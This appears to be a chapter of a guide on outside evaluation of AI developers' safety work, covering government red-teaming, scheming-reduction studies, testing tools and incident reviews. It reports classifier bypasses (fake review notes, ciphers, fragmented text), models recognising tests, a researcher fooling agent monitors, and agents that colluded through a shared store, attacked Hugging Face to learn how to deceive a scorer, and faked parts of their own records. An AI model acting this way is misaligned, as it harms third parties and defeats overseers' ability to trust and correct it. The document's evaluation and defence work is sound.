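Honest providers also choose their own hidden instructions and randomness settings, often without documenting them, and these can change the answers as much as a different model would. An auditor who compares the service with her own copy of the model under just one set of instructions and settings may therefore wrongly accuse a provider. She has to decide beforehand which variations count as the same model.

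These methods were designed for models with public weights, which the auditor can run herself. Because Larkmoor's model is closed, she would need the company's help or an attested audit that ties each answer to the tested model. Without either, she can save the answers from her audit and compare them with later ones, which may reveal that something has changed but not what. She should include weapons requests in the comparison, because a change in how the model handles them might not appear in its answers on other topics, such as cooking.

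## How outside experts help developers build safer systems

A developer gains little by rigging a test meant only to find faults in its own system, because it and the outside expert both want to find them. The model may still detect that it is being tested. Larkmoor's technical adviser gave this kind of help when she read thirty harmful answers and suggested a fix. Outside experts also develop fixes with a company's researchers, build testing tools, and advise on how the company designs and checks its systems.

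| Form of help | What goes in | What the experts do | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-finding and repair | Early safeguards, unprotected models, internal rules | Attack the system, report what worked, attack the repaired version | Fault reports and a changed product | The repair stops one attack but not similar ones; nobody retests |
| Joint work on a remedy | A model to train, shared data and tests | Measure a behaviour, help train it away, measure again | A retrained model or a new filter | The model only behaves better when it recognises a test |
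| Testing tools | Test questions, or records of what a model did | Write software that runs tests or sorts the results | Scores, and a short list of records to read | The software misjudges answers; all its users share the same blind spots |
| Advice on process | Interviews, documents, code | Compare the company's practice with a description of good practice | Recommendations | The company ignores them, or the advice is wrong |

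### Attack, repair and attack again

In July 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing body, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

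The discovery required expertise in both ordinary software and language models. A software specialist working alone might have found two apparently harmless bugs and looked no further, and a language model specialist might have missed the bugs entirely.

Between May and August 2025, the UK's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again, with meetings about once a week. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed fault reports. Some of these led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct how it enforced its rules, or retrain its classifiers. AISI also found errors in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without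 setting off the filters.

OpenAI gave AISI access that customers don't get, including prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning can see why it let a request through, so engineers can fix the mistake without guessing at its cause. But the extra access also helped AISI find some faults that a real attacker would struggle to find, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the danger customers faced.

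OpenAI reports that by the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many alarms while developing one. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one, but it had switched off bans for AISI's testers.

Anthropic gave the government bodies US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to misuse its Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers could get past the classifiers simply by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this weakness. Testers also disguised requests with ciphers and broke harmful text into innocent-looking fragments.

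One universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. This takes more work than a patch, but it can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. Larkmoor faced the same choice with its long conversations. It could have blocked the phrases that led to harmful answers, but a filter that checks the whole conversation might also catch new ones.

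Most of the public evidence for this comes from the two companies, which published their accounts on the same day. Anthropic gives no success rates or repair times, and OpenAI does not say whether CAISI retried its attack after the repair. NIST (2025), the American standards agency that includes CAISI, credits the work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and adds that the work is also meant to help governments understand AI's risks.

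Outside experts also need to retest a system after the developer fixes it, which is not always possible. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and may well have fixed the vulnerability, but a configuration problem in the released version prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

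### Training a model not to scheme

Outside experts can help developers look for a fix when nobody knows how to solve a problem. In 2025, Apollo Research did this with OpenAI in a study of scheming, in which a model pursues a secret aim. Researchers cannot observe such an aim directly, so they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the example of a model pretending to have finished a job.

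The researchers wrote a short set of rules and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, treat doubtful actions as violations, and refuse the task and tell a human if it cannot follow the rules. Punishing individual lies might only teach a model to lie more carefully. The researchers hoped that a model that reasoned from principles would apply them in new situations.

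They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments. Different researchers had built these separately from the training environments, so that a model could not do well just by recalling what it learned in training.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations that resemble real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

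The first two rates fell by a factor of about 30, but the third fell by a factor of only about two. OpenAI cautions that it measured the third rate differently, so the reductions are not directly comparable, and says it does not fully understand why that rate fell less.

Evaluation awareness may be part of the reason. After the training, the models wrote more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such thoughts from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests.

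In the worst case, better recognition of tests could explain almost all of the measured drop. If o3's true rate had stayed at 13 per cent, but the model now recognised 97 per cent of tests and behaved perfectly in those, the researchers would have measured about 0.4 per cent. Nothing suggests that recognition rose this much, and the fall in deception in realistic conversations suggests that the training did some good outside obvious tests. The real benefit is probably smaller than thirtyfold, but the study cannot show how much smaller. OpenAI also says that rare but serious failures remained.

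OpenAI did most of the training. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis but also built training environments, so it was partly judging its own work. Apollo had limited access to the models' hidden reasoning throughout the project. The researchers needed this access for the editing experiment that revealed the main reason to doubt their result.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warns that the newer model may be less aware of tests, or may only mention them less often.

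Developers and outside experts can also build misuse classifiers together. Anthropic developed one for nuclear misuse with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the company already uses the classifier on conversations with Claude and that early data suggests it works well. People can count the false alarms by reading the conversations it flags, but counting the dangerous conversations it misses is much harder because nobody knows how many there were.

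### Tools that run tests and read the results

Outsiders can also help a developer by giving it better tools. AISI released its testing platform, Inspect, as free open-source software in 2024. A user supplies the test questions, the procedure and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test on the model and records what happens. According to AISI, it supports multi-turn conversations, tasks in which the model uses software tools, and grading by a second model. AISI has also published dozens of ready-made tests for it. If Larkmoor and an outside tester both use Inspect, the tester can rerun the company's test without rebuilding it.

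Inspect runs tests that people have already designed. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in 2025, automates more of the exploration. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant working at a company that is hiding a safety problem. One AI model then plays the users and simulates the software, while the model under test responds. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for worrying behaviour. AISI's researchers built their simulated coding assistant on Petri.

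Docent, a tool from the nonprofit Transluce, helps researchers read the records of what AI agents did. An agent can produce hundreds of pages in a single task, and few researchers have time to read thousands of these records. With Docent, a researcher can ask where agents cheated or got stuck, and an AI model searches the records and groups similar cases. AISI has released two similar tools, Inspect Scout and Transect. Researchers need to check the records because scores alone can mislead. In July 2026, AISI said it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

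The accuracy of these tools depends mainly on the AI model that does the judging and on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose Larkmoor has records of 10,000 agent tasks, 20 of which the agent sabotaged. A tool that catches 90 per cent of the sabotage and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other records will produce 18 correct flags and about 100 false ones. A researcher can easily read 118 records, so the tool is useful for finding faults. But if Larkmoor calculated its sabotage rate from the number of flags, it would overstate the rate about sixfold.

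The user can check the flags by reading them. To learn what the tool missed, she also needs to read a random sample of the records it passed, or plant known cases of sabotage and see how many it finds. AISI has published a statistical method for measuring how reliable AI judges are, and it designed Transect to let evaluators check their interpretation against the original record.

### Advice that ends in recommendations

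An adviser on process examines how people build and manage a system, then recommends changes in a report. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed prototype for this kind of work. Kim and her colleagues call it assurance because they see audits as punitive and backward-looking, although accountants would call much of it advice.

The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and people the system affects. She interviews them about every stage of the system's life, from deciding whether to use AI through monitoring after release, and collects data, code, models and documents. For each topic, she grades the process and its result separately, using a table that describes four levels from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". She also gives the whole system one of four grades, the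 lowest of which means she did not get enough access to judge.

The assessor's recommendations come from the same table. If a team is at the second level on a topic, its next steps are in the description of the third level. For example, a team at the second level on how well the system fits into existing work has studied how people do the task today, but may not yet have agreement from those people's managers to change it. The assessor recommends getting that agreement. When she returns, she checks whether the team got it and, if not, what prevented it.

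Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large company that had used the first to label business documents. A public agency was still testing the second, which helps allocate housing assistance, and the researchers interviewed seven people about it. They also asked six experts in auditing and governance for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. The researchers report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

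This evidence is modest, as the researchers acknowledge. The company had already retired the document tool, so no recommendation could improve it. The researchers also used that tool's trial to design and correct the prototype, so the trial is a weak test of the finished version. Nobody they interviewed about the housing tool represented the people seeking housing, though affected people are one of the six roles. The table also gives every topic equal weight. That may be reasonable for a document tool, but at Larkmoor a poor fit with office routines would count as much as weak safeguards against weapons requests.

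Still, few methods of this kind have even this much support. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools had no evidence that they were usable or effective.

Advice to frontier developers on process is more often about their tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that people reviewing a developer's methods may recommend new test scenarios to fill gaps, or scoring rules that leave less to the grader's judgement. For example, a reviewer might notice that all of Larkmoor's weapons tests assume a user with a chemistry degree. Larkmoor could then add tests with novices, and might find that the model is most dangerous when it explains the basics.

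### What a list of repairs leaves open

Suppose outside experts find twelve faults in Larkmoor's safeguards and the company repairs them all. Larkmoor's customers would find this reassuring, even though it doesn't establish an upper limit on how often the safeguards fail or how many faults remain.

The earlier formula, by which 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.1 per cent, works only if the tests are a random sample from a stated population of requests. Red-teamers instead look where they expect to find faults, and they change their approach as they learn. The number of faults they report depends on their skill, time and access as well as on the product. If a rival repaired only two faults, it might have better safeguards than Larkmoor, or it might have worse testers.

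Repeating the old attacks after the repairs doesn't provide a limit either. OpenAI used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol and tried the best one on CyberGym, a collection of security tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker succeeded at 10.0 per cent of the tasks. The rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

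That zero is good evidence about one attack. AISI also tested the safeguards over several rounds before the release in July 2026, and OpenAI improved them after each round. Every time, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing an attack on a piece of software. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Someone who saw only the list of repairs would have thought the safeguards were much stronger than AISI did.

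### Estimating the faults nobody found

To estimate how many faults remain, software inspectors use a method borrowed from biologists who count fish. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

Suppose one team finds 20 faults in Larkmoor's safeguards, another finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 faults, or half. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 faults are half of a total of 30:

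total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different faults, because 10 of the 35 reports are duplicates. About 5 faults therefore remain unfound.

Small numbers make this estimate unstable. If the lists had shared 7 faults, the formula would give a total of about 43, with 15 unfound. If they had shared 13, the total would be about 23, with only one unfound.

The formula also assumes that the teams work independently. If both use the same testing tool or have read about the same famous jailbreaks, they will find many of the same faults, and the estimate will be too low. If one team consists of biologists and the other of hackers, they may find almost none of the same faults, and the estimate will be far too high.

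The formula also assumes that all faults are about equally easy to find. Suppose Larkmoor's safeguards really have 100 faults, 20 easy and 80 hard. The first team finds 16 easy faults and 4 hard ones, and the second finds 12 easy faults and 3 hard ones. Even if the teams work independently, about 10 faults should appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. With lists of 20 and 15 faults and an overlap of 10, the formula again gives a total of 30, but 75 faults remain unfound, not the 5 that this estimate implies.

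Jailbreaks are probably the most serious problem for AI safeguards. Some are widely known, but others take experts weeks to find, and a determined attacker may spend that long looking.

The faults must also stay the same while both teams search. They don't when a developer works with government institutes on repairs, because the developer deliberately changes the system after every round. Larkmoor could freeze one version for both teams, but it would then have to leave known faults unfixed for longer.

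Finally, somebody has to decide when two reports describe the same fault. In ordinary software, the reports may point to the same line of code, but in a language model, two ciphers that both defeat the filter could be two faults or one inability to read disguised text. Larkmoor can change the estimate considerably by changing the rule for matching reports. Even a perfect count would give a universal jailbreak the same weight as a trick that works on a single question.

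If two similar teams produce a high estimate, Larkmoor has a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate from them is not a good reason to stop.

### When a test reaches a real company

Outside testing can also do harm. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with Irregular, a start-up that evaluates models for leading developers. In such a test, the model is supposed to attack practice computers on a closed network.

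ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that all three developers named Irregular's test environment, and that OpenAI blamed a "testing environment misconfiguration". Irregular replied that this was not a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action, and that it had no open issues. This explanation of the cause may be accurate, but the organisations that the models attacked had not agreed to take part in a test.

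EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's case, an error had left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the instructions told the models that they had no internet access. The instructions therefore gave a model some reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had reached outside systems in six of them, across three incidents.

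Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random sample of 3,000 runs, it would have had about an 88 per cent chance of missing all six. When a single run can harm a stranger, the tester needs to check every run, for example by using software to search the network records for any outside address.

Anthropic called the incidents an operational failure rather than an alignment failure, and said Claude had not deliberately tried to escape. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. A model that continues an attack after recognizing that its target is a real business is itself flawed, regardless of who left the connection open. Anthropic later said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

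The UK institute, AISI, had a similar problem in 2026, when it discovered during a routine cyber evaluation that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Even a careful government body can therefore make a dangerous mistake, and the model's behaviour deserves as much attention as the network settings.

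Irregular's case also shows a risk of relying on a few specialists, because problems at one small company affected three of the largest developers. A basic precaution is to have a harmless program on the test machine try to contact several outside addresses, and to start the test only if every attempt fails. The developer can also put its own barrier around the tester's network, so that a single mistake does not open a connection to the outside. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration errors.

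Repairs can also hinder users. OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they can get in the way of legitimate users. It lets those users retry a request on a less capable model. A security engineer who cannot get help finding a flaw in her own software may leave it unfixed, so a developer should count blocked legitimate requests as well as stopped attacks.

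### Safer than it would otherwise have been

Showing that outside help made Larkmoor's system safer requires comparing the system with the one Larkmoor would have built without that help, because Larkmoor's own engineers might have found the same faults a week later.

Before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much of a safety improvement came from any one group's reports. AISI reports that its experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. This is a large improvement, though AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But developers don't depend on AISI alone. OpenAI, for example, describes more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing of its biological safeguards, in three campaigns.

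In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost much less to break.

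Anthropic and OpenAI make the two stronger models, and both have worked closely with the government institutes. This does not show that the institutes' help made the models stronger, because Google DeepMind also has a research partnership with AISI, and companies that invite outside testers may care more about safeguards and spend more on them. The ranking also depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried. AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards within hours, using inside information that FAR.AI's imagined attacker would not have.

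The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are better evidence of a real contribution. OpenAI describes them as novel, so its own testers had apparently missed them, and CAISI showed that the attack worked. It is unclear how long the flaws would otherwise have stayed open, or whether anyone would have exploited them.

Larkmoor could measure the outside experts' contribution more directly by keeping their findings from its staff at first. The experts would test a model before release and give a sealed list of faults to a trusted third person. Larkmoor's staff would keep testing for two weeks, then open the list. If the experts had found twelve faults and the staff had independently found nine of them, the experts' main contribution would be the other three, plus two weeks' warning of the nine. Larkmoor should do this only before release, when a delay in repairing a fault cannot hurt customers.

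Kim and colleagues say that a true test of their method would need a randomised study over several years, in which researchers diagnose problems, help organisations fix them, and compare the results with those of other approaches or the organisations' usual practice. There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups, but Larkmoor could randomise within the company. It might choose twenty parts of its safeguards and randomly assign ten to outside experts and ten to its own staff, with both groups spending the same number of hours. A separate team that had worked on none of them would then attack all twenty with new methods, without knowing which group had worked on which, and record how long each took to break.

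If the outsiders' ten parts lasted much longer than the other ten, Larkmoor would have good evidence that the outsiders' help was worth more than the same hours of its own staff's time. For a fair comparison, Larkmoor would have to keep the two groups apart, because engineers who learn a useful trick from the outsiders will want to use it in all twenty parts. Larkmoor might reasonably prefer that to a cleaner experiment.

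## Outside review of risk reports and evaluators inside companies

An outsider who lists the weak steps in Larkmoor's draft safety argument lets the company fix them. If she also publishes her opinion of the argument, she is checking the company for everyone else. In several recent engagements with frontier developers, outside reviewers have done both.

### Reviewing a company's own risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding flaws in code or poisoning the data used to train its successors, and argued that each added little risk.

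According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small METR team the report's full text on 11 February, including five passages it planned to withhold from the public. The team also read a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing staff and asked more than two dozen questions, some of which took several rounds to answer.

METR assessed the redactions separately. It asked whether Anthropic's stated reasons were accurate, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harm to the public, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic said that four redactions protected intellectual property and the fifth protected public safety. METR thought one of the first four was only commercially sensitive. It accepted all five, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Readers can't see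 the redacted text, but they know that an outside reviewer has read it and that it had little influence on the reviewer's conclusions.

METR then graded 15 claims on the quality of the reasoning, the clarity of the information, and how much METR agreed with them. It found "significant issues" in the reasoning behind eight of the 15, meaning issues that introduce real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. The table shows the main conclusion and the four general claims supporting it.

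| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
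| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limited hidden reasoning and planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Agree |

METR agreed that Anthropic had found no dangerous goals, but wasn't sure that Anthropic would have found them if they existed. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more.

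Its other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had at first answered differently. Three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question or felt pressure to change their minds. METR couldn't tell which without a fuller description of the follow-up.

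METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, though it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve the launch would not have had it.

### What the company changed

Anthropic received METR's draft on 25 February and finished a revised report by 3 March. After reading the revised report, METR (2026) dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as a source of bad goals, although earlier training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objections about evaluation awareness and the staff survey.

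These changes improved the argument, but they did not make the model safer. Some of METR's other recommendations could do more for safety, such as monitoring nearly all use of the coding tool Claude Code instead of 10 per cent.

A favourable review of a corrected report can also make readers think too highly of the company's original reasoning. METR avoided this by publishing its reviews of both versions, and it recommends that readers use the first (METR, 2026). It again published two versions when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk from models that automate research (METR, 2026).

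Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing its review of the sabotage report. It did not use this veto, though METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed. METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have noticed if no review appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block publication.

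The arrangement began with a trial in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the company's models from that summer as practice for possible future obligations under its safety framework. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model penalised in this way might learn to leave such thoughts out, and people monitoring its reasoning would then miss them.

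Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning, apparently unaware that this was an error. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a very weak check, but the right to speak to staff privately is valuable.

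### A report on four companies

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a larger project, the Frontier Risk Report. This time METR wrote its own assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of reviewing a company's argument about one model. The four companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how their staff used the models.

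METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company made a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

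The evidence included benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and incidents that the companies had reported privately. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model and attacking the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a current model would have to plan such an attack in written reasoning, which monitors can read. If the monitors had read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attack almost immediately.

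METR can repeat this kind of assessment periodically. For risks from misaligned models, it considers this much more promising than a review tied to a public launch. A launch review can come too late for a model that has already spent months writing code inside the company, and it never happens for a model that the company doesn't release.

The disadvantage is that readers can't easily compare the companies. METR reports that their monitoring systems varied in quality, but Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research notes that METR deliberately made comparisons very hard by not attributing some findings. Companies probably share more under these terms, but a customer choosing between two of them learns much less.

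### Conclusions from evidence that readers cannot see

Both projects involve "evidence-laundering", Shlegeris's term for conclusions that rest on undisclosed facts. The term does not cover a plain fact that readers can't check. If an assessor states that Larkmoor's model failed 30 of 2,000 tests, readers have to trust that she isn't lying, but they can draw their own conclusion from the number. If she gives only a verdict, they also have to trust her judgement.

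In its February review, METR withdrew two objections after Anthropic responded to them. The first was that Anthropic had not given the model's score on a test of deliberate but very rare failures. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low, and METR reported this. The second concerned why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause, but METR did not publish the explanation, so readers can't judge it for themselves.

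The argument for this arrangement is that companies won't publish some of the most useful evidence, such as how they train their models, because competitors could use it. Unless an outside reviewer can see this evidence in confidence, the public would have to take the company's word for it.

Private evidence can also weaken a company's safety argument. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it closely resembled its predecessor. After learning in confidence how the training had changed, METR concluded that the differences were too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong reassurance. The public learned of METR's conclusion without seeing the training details.

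The argument against relying on private evidence is that nobody else can find the reviewer's mistakes. If she publishes her evidence, many other researchers can check her reasoning, including some more sceptical than she is. The company also controls most of the private evidence, so she may never learn of a bad result that she didn't think to ask about.

Outside reviews do not always depend on undisclosed company evidence. Shlegeris's examples include Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' reasoning and an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme.

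An assessor who uses only public evidence has to decide how to treat a company that publishes very little. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI developers, initially gave Google a poor security score partly because it published so little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this score made the ratings less credible. But if the assessor instead guesses how good a company's security is, a company with unusually bad security can improve its score by staying silent.

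A reviewer can reduce the problem by publishing specific facts where possible and identifying each conclusion that depends on private ones, so that readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. METR tried to identify such conclusions in its reviews of Anthropic.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks in which an agent proves it succeeded by retrieving hidden text. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the collection.

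For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used a shared software store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

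The agents had soon worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They looked for ways to deceive it, and apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They told OpenAI that this selection might be incomplete, and on a later visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check the larger set, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

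OpenAI also let METR question nine of its researchers and gave it about $400,000 in computing credits, but METR took no payment for the work.

The investigators could not run the prototype model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but not test what the agents would have done under slightly different instructions.

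The two sides had also agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned repairs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could do neither for the main model at OpenAI.

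Some of the evidence might have been unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had successfully faked part of the record of their own actions, though every case the investigators found was small and obvious. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over a system that ran the software store. The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have altered the board in any important way, but could not rule it out.

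The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They could not have covered so much material in six days without AI, but also using a model from another company could have given them an independent check.

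OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, except for the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR was allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without marking the removal in the text, and METR said OpenAI had not. The investigators also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

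They also disclosed that, while drafting, they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions. The disclosure is useful because readers could not have detected this pressure from the text.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions the METR and Redwood assessment and says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. But the METR team did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the team's remit. The team's involvement therefore does not imply approval of OpenAI's explanation or repairs.

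### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

The investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack. An embedded evaluator would already have been there. Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but are based inside a developer, with continuing access to the developer's staff, systems and records.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators as part of a call for slower development of advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, and OpenAI committed to do the same.

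CNBC reported in October that Anthropic would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behaved in line with human values. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the time being. Anthropic was also discussing a trial of some "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts.

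The pledges left the most important terms open. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Suppose Larkmoor takes on two embedded evaluators. One reads training logs, talks to anyone she likes, and publishes her findings without asking permission. The other tests finished models and sends confidential memos to the head of safety. The public can rely on only the first to disclose what Larkmoor would prefer to hide.

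According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged developers in a September open letter to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also wanted developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff.

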